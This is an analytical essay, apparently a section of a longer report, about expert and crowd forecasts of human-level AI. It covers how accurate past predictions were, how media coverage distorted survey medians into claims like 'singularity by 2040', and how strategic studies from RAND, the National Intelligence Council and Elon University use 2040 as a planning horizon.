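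The disagreement between groups is clearer when they answered the same question. Experts and superforecasters were three years apart on AGI and two on the eight-hour tasks. The public's date for those tasks was nine years later than the superforecasters'. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the others. These gaps are all much smaller than the 56 years between the HLMI and full-automation dates in 2024, which came from random subsets of a single group. Except for the regional gap in 2016, the choice of question has affected the date more than the choice of group.

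The groups probably also differ in what they know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code the company added to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. People who see this every day may well expect AI to take over the rest of their work, and few of them took part in the AI Impacts surveys.

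But these figures measure how much work AI systems do, not how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues point out that success on benchmarks may not make people more productive, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Even so, they argue that the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years should be taken seriously.

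Companies now publish many such figures, so outsiders can consider information that the respondents of December 2024 did not have. The institute's experts, some of whom work at these companies, answered in spring 2026 and still gave 2050. The superforecasters, who mostly lack inside knowledge, gave a slightly earlier date. If information alone explained the disagreement, the experts should have expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did.

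Incentives may also affect the dates, though nobody has measured by how much. An early date helps a company raise money and recruit staff, and the companies themselves collect the figures that support it. Academics who work on other methods have some incentive to think the current ones will stall. The institute can reward its panellists for accuracy only on questions it can settle within a few years, so they have no more to gain than anyone else from being right about AGI in 2050.

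## How well such forecasts have done

No forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can be confirmed until HLMI exists, and it is too early to call a median date in the 2040s wrong. Researchers have therefore tested such forecasts indirectly, by collecting old predictions of human-level AI, checking AI researchers' predictions about single tasks, and scoring forecasts that came due within a year. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many tasks AI would master in the next few years, but less accurate about which ones. So far, people's accuracy on short-range forecasts has been little help in judging whose HLMI forecasts are right.

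### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

An old complaint about AI forecasting is that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range makes a researcher's work sound relevant, and nobody can prove it wrong before the researcher retires. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this claim against 95 dated predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. If the only date given was for superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

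Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this "weak evidence" for the complaint, which seems right, because two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. They found no support for a rival theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

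The time between making a prediction and the date it gave for AI looked much the same in the 33 non-expert predictions, and in 15 predictions that had already failed, as it did in the experts' predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise added anything. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. That rules out, for example, a 1980 forecast that AI would take fifty years.

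The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were an expert, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three other people appeared in both groups.

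The pattern of distances partly holds after the correction. Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, using a wider range of 10 to 25 years. That range included 54 percent of the predictions by AGI researchers and 47 percent of those by futurists, but only 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. Another 23 percent of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in all three groups, but the data are sparse, and the complaint fits AGI researchers much better than other AI researchers.

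AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which has 65 predictions and leaves out duplicates and survey results. The median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until the predicted date was 0.13. If everyone had kept to one fixed date, the correlation would have been −1, because that date would have been a year closer each year.

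This supports the complaint, with two reservations. Most of the predictions come from a period of about twenty years, which leaves little time for the distance to change. They are also public statements, which people are more likely to make when they have something exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar groups, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

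Forecasters aren't necessarily careless if their predicted date always stays the same number of years away. Suppose someone thinks HLMI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough with a 3 percent chance of happening each year. She will always put the 50 percent date about 23 years ahead (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5). Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between progress by "grind", which project managers predict quite well, and progress that needs new insights, which almost nobody can date.

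The AI Impacts surveys offer a better test because they asked similar people the same question several times. The expected wait for a 50 percent chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Up to 2022 it shrank by about a year per year, as it would if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and it then fell by 20 years in two and a half years. Neither change fits the claim that the expected wait stays the same.

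Respondents could still go back to placing AI a fixed number of years away. The last two surveys gave waits of 24 and 18 years, both within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular. If later surveys also give about 18 years, the complaint that the date keeps receding will look justified again. The wait for general AI on Metaculus has already stopped shrinking. A shrinking wait shows that respondents aren't repeating the old number, but it doesn't show that the new date is accurate.

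### The tasks of 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily judge this, since a laboratory may be able to build a machine that folds laundry but choose not to.

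In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the answers of respondents who had named years. Because the survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The respondents' probabilities implied about nine.

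He also calculated a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

over all the tasks, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's analysis. Making every wait one and a half times as long, or dividing it by one and a half, worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29. The respondents had therefore judged the general pace of progress quite well.

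The respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and so gave each a 31 percent chance, would have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69), much the same as the respondents. Nobody in 2016 had that information, and Levermore's method rounds probabilities down, which counts against the respondents. They did know something about the order in which tasks would be achieved, because shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

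In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened. By his count, the dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. He was most impressed by the forecast that AI would be able to write a school essay in 2023, which he judged correct.

This success depends on the form of the question. Alexander used the median of the respondents who named years, but the published date, which combines both forms of the question, was 2026. That date was about three years too late, a respectable error for a seven-year forecast.

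### The same questions in 2022

Alexander was much less impressed by the 2022 round, which repeated the 32 tasks. Nine of them had already happened, or happened within months, but the respondents had put all nine in the future. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early. If those probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 tasks would have happened that early.

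AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. A poker program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this counted as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. They may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI had already done, and so misread the question as a harder one. But that can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years. The judges ruled that ChatGPT achieved those five three months after the survey closed.

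Alexander counted nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast and none that it achieved later. This tally exaggerates the bias, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest of the 2022 forecasts was for 2024, so no task could yet be late. The order of the tasks is a fairer test, but the respondents did badly on that too, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. The task they expected soonest was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done when Alexander wrote.

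Similar people answered the same questions much less accurately in 2022 than in 2016. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem instead of working out a date. If AI first does a task in 2023, someone who answered "six years" in both surveys will have been off by one year the first time and by five the second. Alexander's comparison of the two surveys partly supports this. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, whereas it would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to their dates and moved six years if they had repeated the same number of years.

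Forecasts for a few tasks moved sharply the other way. The expected date for proving publishable mathematical theorems came 29 years closer, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition came 24 years closer. Respondents therefore tended most to name a standard number of years for tasks that seemed only moderately difficult, while they did revise their forecasts for the hardest ones.

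### Which predictions have come true

The table gives the published 50 percent dates for some of the best-known predictions.

| Task | Survey | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Alexander's judges had not counted it as achieved in 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved by 2023, about three years early |
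| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Date still ahead |
| Do the work of a retail salesperson better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2031 | Date still ahead |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2016 | 2049 | Date still ahead |
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Date still ahead |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model without help | 2023 | 2028 | Date still ahead |

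Only the essay forecast has a clear result. The translation forecast was judged the year before its predicted date, and language models have improved a great deal since, so it would be wrong to count it as a miss. Judges could also disagree about what "most types of text" includes.

The two software tasks were probably feasible well before the forecast date of 2028. By the end of 2025, AI systems were fixing about four in five of the real software bugs in a standard test. An AI system also scored above the human experts' baseline on a set of machine learning problems that included fine-tuning a small language model. Those problems are close to what the survey described but not identical, because they came with working code to improve.

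AI Impacts reports that respondents in the 2023 round expected AI to write a bestselling book by about 2030, nearly twenty years earlier than those in the 2016 round had.

A new grading of all 32 tasks would now be more informative than either of the two from 2023, because more of the forecasts have come due. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing 20 of the tasks within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026.

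### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Benchmarks are standard tests that give AI systems a score, which avoids many of these arguments about what counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares end-of-2025 results with forecasts from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media.

| Benchmark | Score before | Median forecast | Result |
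|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters got two of the five almost exactly right, overestimated one and underestimated two. Their largest miss was on Cybench, where they expected the best score to rise by 27 percentage points and it rose by 47. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in some forecasters' written explanations. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that would make their systems look dangerous. The second group partly misjudged what companies would publish, rather than what AI could do.

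These people expected HLMI earlier than typical researchers did, half of them by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. Yet they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains some of the gap, but not most of it. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 percent did.

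Forecasters in the group who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two sides were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of resolved forecasts therefore gave no reason to prefer the earlier or the later dates for HLMI.

### Whether accuracy on tasks carries over to HLMI

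Levermore thinks the 2016 results should make a sceptic trust the researchers' longer forecasts slightly more. People who forecast well on one topic tend to do well on others. But he found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over several decades.

There are reasons to expect less skill from forecasts that look decades ahead. Research cited by Armstrong and Sotala finds that experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has received that kind of feedback on a forecast of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

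Another problem is that the date of HLMI depends on whichever task takes longest. If AI learns to write essays and code ten years early but robots remain clumsy, the average task arrives early but the date of HLMI doesn't change. The 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about robots and games, so their record doesn't show whether the HLMI date should be moved earlier or later.

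Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and involve few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. An AI system can therefore beat the experts on such a test without being able to replace them. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They also report that test questions have turned up in AI training data, which can raise scores without any gain in ability.

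Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades apart. Better benchmark forecasts won't settle their disagreement, because one takes the scores as a measure of progress towards doing all human work and the other thinks no benchmark tests the remaining difficulties.

Revenue is some evidence against the objection that AI is good only at tests, because customers pay for useful work. The three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, faster than people with early HLMI dates had predicted. But a product can be worth billions while failing at most of what people do, so revenue doesn't show how close AI is to HLMI.

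Forecasters with a better record than AI researchers also seem to find the subject difficult. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but their advantage on the AI questions was about 70 percent as large. The AI questions may just have been harder.

Grace and colleagues treat the disagreement among their respondents and the effects of question wording as signs that the forecasts are inaccurate. They add that averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good one, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. This works when people err in different directions and their errors cancel. If many respondents choose a number of years because it sounds reasonable for a hard problem, they share an error that a larger survey would not remove.

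## How a survey median becomes "the singularity by 2040"

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports the same result as AGI "by 2040 at the latest", under a subheading about the singularity. Different writers introduced these changes. Most worked from someone else's summary and altered only one or two details, such as the name of the event, the probability, the range, the year or the age of the survey.

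### Tim Urban's essay

Müller and Bostrom deliberately kept the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) out of their 2012–13 questionnaire. In January 2015, Tim Urban presented the poll's median dates as dates for AGI in an essay on his blog, Wait But Why. He defined AGI as AI at least as intellectually capable as a human "across the board". The respondents had given their dates for a lower standard, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

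He also labeled 2022 the "optimistic" year, 2040 the "realistic" one and 2075 the "pessimistic" one, though the questionnaire had used only percentages. Calling 2040 "realistic" makes a median sound like a prediction.

Urban was otherwise fairly careful with the poll on Wait But Why. He quoted the question, kept all three percentages and warned that the statistics were speculative. He added a second poll, which the author James Barrat had taken at an AGI conference. Of those respondents, 42 percent expected AGI by 2030, another 25 percent by 2050, 20 percent by 2100 and 10 percent after 2100, while 2 percent answered "never". Urban thought the two polls agreed quite well, but they are less independent than they look, because the 2040 median in the first poll also came from people at AGI conferences.

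Urban did not date the singularity to 2040 either. He guessed that the median respondent would expect superintelligence about 20 years after AGI, which gave him 2060. He called this a ballpark figure, but a few lines later he described it as the "median opinion" of the world's AI experts, although none of them had been asked for such a date.

The essay had a large and influential audience. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of the blog. Guan (2015) recommended the essay and its first part as a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. The advertising agency Ogilvy used the poll's medians in a document on the future of work, taking them from the blog rather than the paper.

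In *Human extinction or immortality in the next 40 years?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one reader summed up Urban's essay as a forecast of superintelligence within 20 to 40 years, but admitted to probably oversimplifying. The summary omits all the probabilities and the 2075 date, and its upper limit of 40 years is less than the 45 that Urban had estimated.

These examples show that people used the essay as a source, but not how much it popularized the 2040 date. Bostrom had published the same medians in *Superintelligence* a year earlier, and even before the poll, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. Urban probably brought the poll to many people who would never have read the paper, though nobody seems to have measured this.

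### AIMultiple's collection of predictions

More recent articles often take the date from AIMultiple, a technology research firm whose analyst Cem Dilmegani keeps an updated collection of AI forecasts. The May 2025 edition, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, covers 8,590 predictions and gives "around 2040" as the answer from current surveys of researchers. Dilmegani describes AGI as another name for the singularity, so a journalist who relies on his page will find the two already treated as one event.

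The number 8,590 is the sum of 5,288 people in surveys of researchers, 3,290 participants on Metaculus and 12 prominent individuals, not the size of a single survey. The Metaculus figure adds up the participants in four questions, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times.

Dilmegani also writes that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's question, but that is roughly the number they invited, and only 170 answered. The February 2026 edition of Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* gives a total of "more than 4,900" for eight surveys, which they reach only if the 380 or so people who never replied are included.

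The table shows what those eight surveys asked, with the dates as Dilmegani gave them in both editions.

| Year of survey | Event | Date given by Dilmegani |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Several milestones, including the Turing test | Around 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 (published as 2061) |
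| 2018 | AI does 99 percent of paid tasks at least as well as an average person | 2068 |
| 2019 | Machines surpass the median worker in over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2019 | The singularity, by name | 45 percent of respondents chose a date before 2060 |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2059 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2040 (published as 2047) |

A larger sample makes an average more precise when everyone is estimating the same thing, but the 2012 and 2018 respondents were estimating different events, so combining them does not improve the estimate of either. The dates also come from people who answered up to fourteen years apart, when the AI systems available were very different.

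For his chart, Dilmegani calculates a weighted average of the predictions made in each year within each category, such as surveys or prediction markets. This can combine answers to different questions. In 2022, 172 people on Metaculus gave 2029 as the date when AI would pass a demanding Turing test, and 81 gave 2035 in answer to a question about when top forecasters would expect the first AGI. Dilmegani does not specify the weights, but if they are the numbers of participants, the average is about 2031, which is not a forecast of either event.

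The collection is still useful as a directory. Readers can follow its links to the original surveys or compare the three rounds that asked the same question.

The headline date in Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* depends on which predictions its editor puts first. The November 2026 edition, which now covers 10,000 predictions, correctly gives the 2023 result as 2047 and includes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. Its range of 50 percent dates from most surveys has changed from 2040–2061 to 2047–2061. Yet its headline answer has moved earlier, from the 2040s to "between late 2020s and early 2030s". The researchers' dates can't explain that change, so the new answer apparently rests on forecasts from entrepreneurs and prediction markets. Further down, a sentence left over from earlier editions still describes a 50 percent chance by 2040 as a consensus.

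### From an even chance to a deadline

Before that correction, Dilmegani wrote of the 2023 survey that high-level machine intelligence "is estimated to occur until 2040". The date was seven years too early, and he left out the 50 percent probability, though he included it in his summary of the 2022 survey directly below.

Rounding 2047 to the nearest decade gives 2050, not 2040. The 2040 figure may come from the half of the respondents who named years, because their combined curve reaches 50 percent in that year. But Dilmegani does not explain the figure, and it may be a mistake.

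ZME Science, a science news site that draws on the same 8,590 predictions, gives the right probability but the wrong year. In a passage headed "Are we closer to the Singularity?", it reports that 2,778 researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The article contrasts this with a decade ago, when it says many researchers thought AGI was a century away. Some did, but the median dates were 2040 in the 2012–13 poll and 2061 in the 2016 survey, so the contrast makes the change of opinion look much bigger than it was.

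The Live Science writer, by contrast, seems to have taken Dilmegani's awkward "until 2040" literally, and so presented a median date as the latest date. Linear interpolation between the published points suggests that the 2023 respondents gave HLMI only about a 37 percent chance of arriving by 2040.

The same article contains a subtler error. Dilmegani had written that most surveys put the date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2061, a range that shows how much the surveys differ. Live Science reported this as a 50 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive between those years. The 2023 survey, again interpolated with straight lines, implies only about a 20 percent chance for that period, because much of the probability falls before 2040 or after 2061.

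Dilmegani's collection has also led to headlines with far earlier dates. In September 2025 the blog intuitivefred888 carried an article about the 8,590 predictions, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The six-month estimate came from one person, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the article added that most respondents expected AGI within the next half-century. By January 2026 the headline in Popular Mechanics was *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought that scientists in general expected the singularity within months.

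### Old answers as a current consensus

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* gives the "academic researcher consensus" as a 50 percent probability of AGI between 2040 and 2050, and credits it to "8 major surveys". The article cites AIMultiple's February 2026 edition, which does cover eight surveys. But Dilmegani's page lists a date in that range for only three of them, and the year it lists for one of those, the 2023 survey, is wrong.

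Dilmegani gives the same range for Müller and Bostrom's poll. ABC Money's writer may have attached the number of surveys to the result of that single poll, or expanded Dilmegani's phrase "in 2040s" into a range. If the poll is the source, the 2026 article presents answers from 2012 and 2013 as what scholars think now.

ABC Money even supplies the scholars' reasons, which are doubts about whether scaling up AI systems can solve problems of reasoning and memory. People who answered ten years before ChatGPT can't have been judging today's language models. (The headline has Stanford researchers expecting AGI in three years, and nothing in the article supports that either.)

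By the end of 2025, a writer could mention "the 2040 consensus" on the singularity as common knowledge. Shimabukuro (2025) did so in an article written with the help of eight chatbots. The article put the earliest plausible arrival at 2030 to 2033 and described this as slightly earlier than the consensus, but an earliest plausible date is not comparable with a median. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 survey is 2027, the year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI. The article's estimate was therefore later than the survey's, and it was for a different event.

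### Which date scholars cite

Scholars also report the results selectively, though not necessarily to mislead. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles in Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint of the 2023 survey. Thirteen gave neither headline date, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and none gave only the FAOL date.

With only seven papers, the true share citing only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42 percent to nearly all, even if the papers were a random sample. The count is slightly better evidence that authors prefer HLMI to FAOL when they give one date. If they chose by coin toss, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be 1 in 64.

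But the papers were not a random sample. Google's ranking determined which ones Adamczewski saw, all were from 2024, and he described his check as brief. The check also can't show why the authors chose the HLMI date. Some may have wanted the earlier date, while others may have thought HLMI was closer to what people mean by AGI.

### Reports that kept the qualifications

Writing for a general audience can include FAOL. VentureBeat, which covers technology for business readers, reported the 2023 survey in an ordinary news story with both definitions and both 50 percent dates. It also gave the years for a 10 percent chance and the condition that science continues undisrupted. It told readers that the wording of questions affects the answers and that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting. The writer had evidently used the paper itself.

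PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also gave both dates and the 50 percent figure when the survey appeared in a journal in 2025. The article presented the results as new and didn't mention that the respondents had answered in October 2023. By the time it was published, AI Impacts had collected the next round of answers.

The PYMNTS article reports the numbers correctly but explains the wait until 2116 as a lag between technical feasibility and the transformation of society. Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL in much the same way.

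## How strategic forecasts use the date

Some strategic documents look ahead to 2040 without predicting human-level AI by then. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study of the period up to 2040, gives no date for human-level AI. *Technology*, a chapter of the US National Intelligence Council's 2021 report *Global Trends 2040*, also gives none in its discussion of AI. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the year is a goal the authors set for governments, not their forecast.

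### Horizons, predictions and scenarios

A planning horizon is the last year a study considers. Researchers choose it before they begin, without having to predict what will happen then. A predicted date is a conclusion someone draws from evidence, for example that an event has a 50 percent chance of happening by that year. A scenario's year is when an imagined future takes place, and its writers may think that future likely, merely possible, or only worth aiming for.

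Forecasters with quite different horizons have settled on the round number 2040. Geist and Lohn began with workshops in 2017 and looked ahead about 25 years, to about 2042. The National Intelligence Council looked ahead two decades from 2021, to 2041. Late in 2023, Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, asked people about "the next 15 or so years", which run to about 2038.

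Horizons also move later with each new edition. The titles of NATO's reports on science and technology trends have given 2040, then 2043, then 2045. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* covered the period to 2040 in its 2010 edition and to 2055 in its 2024 edition. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier between 2016 and 2024. A year that stays about the same distance from the publication date in each edition is probably a horizon, although old predictions of human-level AI sometimes moved later in the same way.

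The word "by" makes it easy to mistake a forecast's horizon for a predicted date. "AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040" may mean that the forecast looked no further than 2040 and found the danger possible within that time, or that the danger is expected around 2040. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a news release about Geist and Lohn's study, can be read either way. Its headline is accurate, since the workshop participants agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040. But RAND had asked them about that year, which came from a project called Security 2040 rather than from an estimate of AI progress. RAND lists 3D printing and the concept of speed as the subjects of the project's other early studies.

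*Global Trends 2040* lost more of its meaning when others summarized it. Global Village Space's *The US' predictions for 2040 are alarming* presents the report as a set of official predictions, including greater dependence on AI. A reader who knows the 2040 date from the 2012–13 poll could easily think American intelligence had confirmed it, but the National Intelligence Council had made no forecast of human-level AI.

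### *Global Trends 2040*

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, has published a *Global Trends* report every four years since 1997, for policymakers at the start of a presidential administration. *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* explains that the Council wants to help people prepare for a range of possible futures, not to offer "a specific prediction of the world in 2040".

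*Global Trends 2040*, a report by the US National Intelligence Council, describes five possible futures. In the most hopeful, the United States and its allies lead a revival of democracy. In the second, the international system is chaotic and major powers ignore its rules. In the third, the United States and China trade heavily while competing for technological dominance. In the fourth, the world splits into self-sufficient blocs. In the fifth, a coalition led by the European Union and China reforms the world after a global food catastrophe. These futures contradict one another, so the Council can't be predicting them all. None of the report's short descriptions of them mentions AI.

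The Council is much more definite in its technology chapter about the uses of AI than about AGI. It writes that by 2040 AI applications "will benefit almost every aspect of life", including healthcare, transport and education. It expects AI to transform almost every industry, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others. It defines AGI as a system that may match or exceed a person's understanding and capacity to learn, but gives no date for it beyond "in the future". A chart of AI's development runs from 1970 to 2060 and includes the label "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The Council cites no survey of researchers in its discussion of AI.

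The National Intelligence Council's disclaimer about prediction does not fit all of its claims. It states without qualification that China will be the most significant rival of the United States in space by 2040. It also projects from growth rates that biotechnology could affect 20 percent of global economic activity by then. In the web version of the chapter, *Structural Forces*, it warns that competition over talent, knowledge and markets could produce new technological leaders in the 2030s. A reader who finds these dated claims a few pages from the passage on AI could reasonably suppose that the Council also has a date for AGI.

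The Council's main strategic conclusion about AI is that countries able to invest in it now will have a disproportionate advantage. It reasons that a country needs decades to build up skilled people, basic knowledge and supply chains, so those that start today will probably lead in 2040. Because this argument is about how long investments take to mature, it doesn't depend on when, or whether, anyone builds AGI.

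### RAND's study of AI and nuclear war

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, for specialists in nuclear security and AI. Geist and Lohn distinguished four paths for AI. It could stall, improve steadily, make a sudden jump that still left machines inferior to people in some respects, or reach superintelligence. They concentrated on steady improvement and the limited jump because they thought a stall would hardly change the nuclear balance, while superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, and nuclear strategy would no longer matter much.

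They wrote that most AI experts did not seem to consider superintelligence imminent or inevitable. They cited no survey for this, although Müller and Bostrom had already published theirs. Their own expectations for 2040 did not require HLMI. They thought an AI system could reasonably be advising leaders on some decisions about escalation by then, and might play parts of military wargames better than any person.

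Geist and Lohn's most detailed example is mobile missile launchers. Russia and China put nuclear missiles on vehicles that keep moving, so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike and must fear retaliation. AI could combine information from many sensors to find the launchers. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to test how much that would help an attacker. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in the air. Covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight, but only one or two warheads from cruise missiles fired from close by. The threat therefore depends on where the attacker bases its weapons as well as on its software, so countries could reduce it through an arms control agreement to keep such weapons at a distance.

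The tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work well. A government that believes its launchers are vulnerable may build more of them, or fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI could have this effect if it works just well enough to create doubt, or if its reputation is exaggerated. The argument doesn't depend on machines reaching human level, or on the year 2040.

A date for human-level AI could matter more to the other main example, an AI system that advises leaders during a crisis. Some participants, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", doubted that AI would change the nuclear balance much. People with this view tend to think that judging whether a crisis is about to turn nuclear is a very broad problem, and that any machine better at it than people would be better than people generally. If they are right, a reliable AI adviser would require something like human-level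 AI. But leaders might trust an unreliable one, which worries Geist and Lohn a good deal. An enemy could corrupt its training data or move forces in a pattern that the system misclassifies as harmless. These dangers could arise long before human-level AI.

Geist and Lohn admit that their sample may have had too few Complacents, because the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. The polls that drew respondents from AGI conferences have much the same problem.

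### Elon University's canvass

Rainie and Anderson, of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used 2040 only as a forecast horizon and did not require respondents to say when AI would reach any particular level. They surveyed technology experts between 4 October and 6 November 2023, and 328 answered at least one part. They mainly asked how life "will have changed by 2040" and what people would probably gain and lose.

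Of the participants, 251 answered multiple-choice questions about how AI would affect 25 aspects of life. More than half expected its effects by 2040 to be more negative than positive for privacy, wealth inequality, elections, warfare, human rights and civility. More than half expected mostly good effects on healthcare, transport, daily work and the economy. Rainie and Anderson call the exercise nonscientific because they did not choose participants at random.

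The canvass of 328 experts on AI by 2040 gives no date for human-level AI. A careless writer could present it as a smaller survey with an earlier forecast, because AI Impacts was surveying its 2,778 researchers in the same month.

Some participants also used the year in their own way. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, made 2040 the setting of a hopeful scenario. In an answer quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he used the word "Ideally" and described an economy that had started to change for the better by then.

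A question about a fixed year can produce a forecast if it asks for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 2040 and asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by then. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

### RAND's 2026 review of the forecasts

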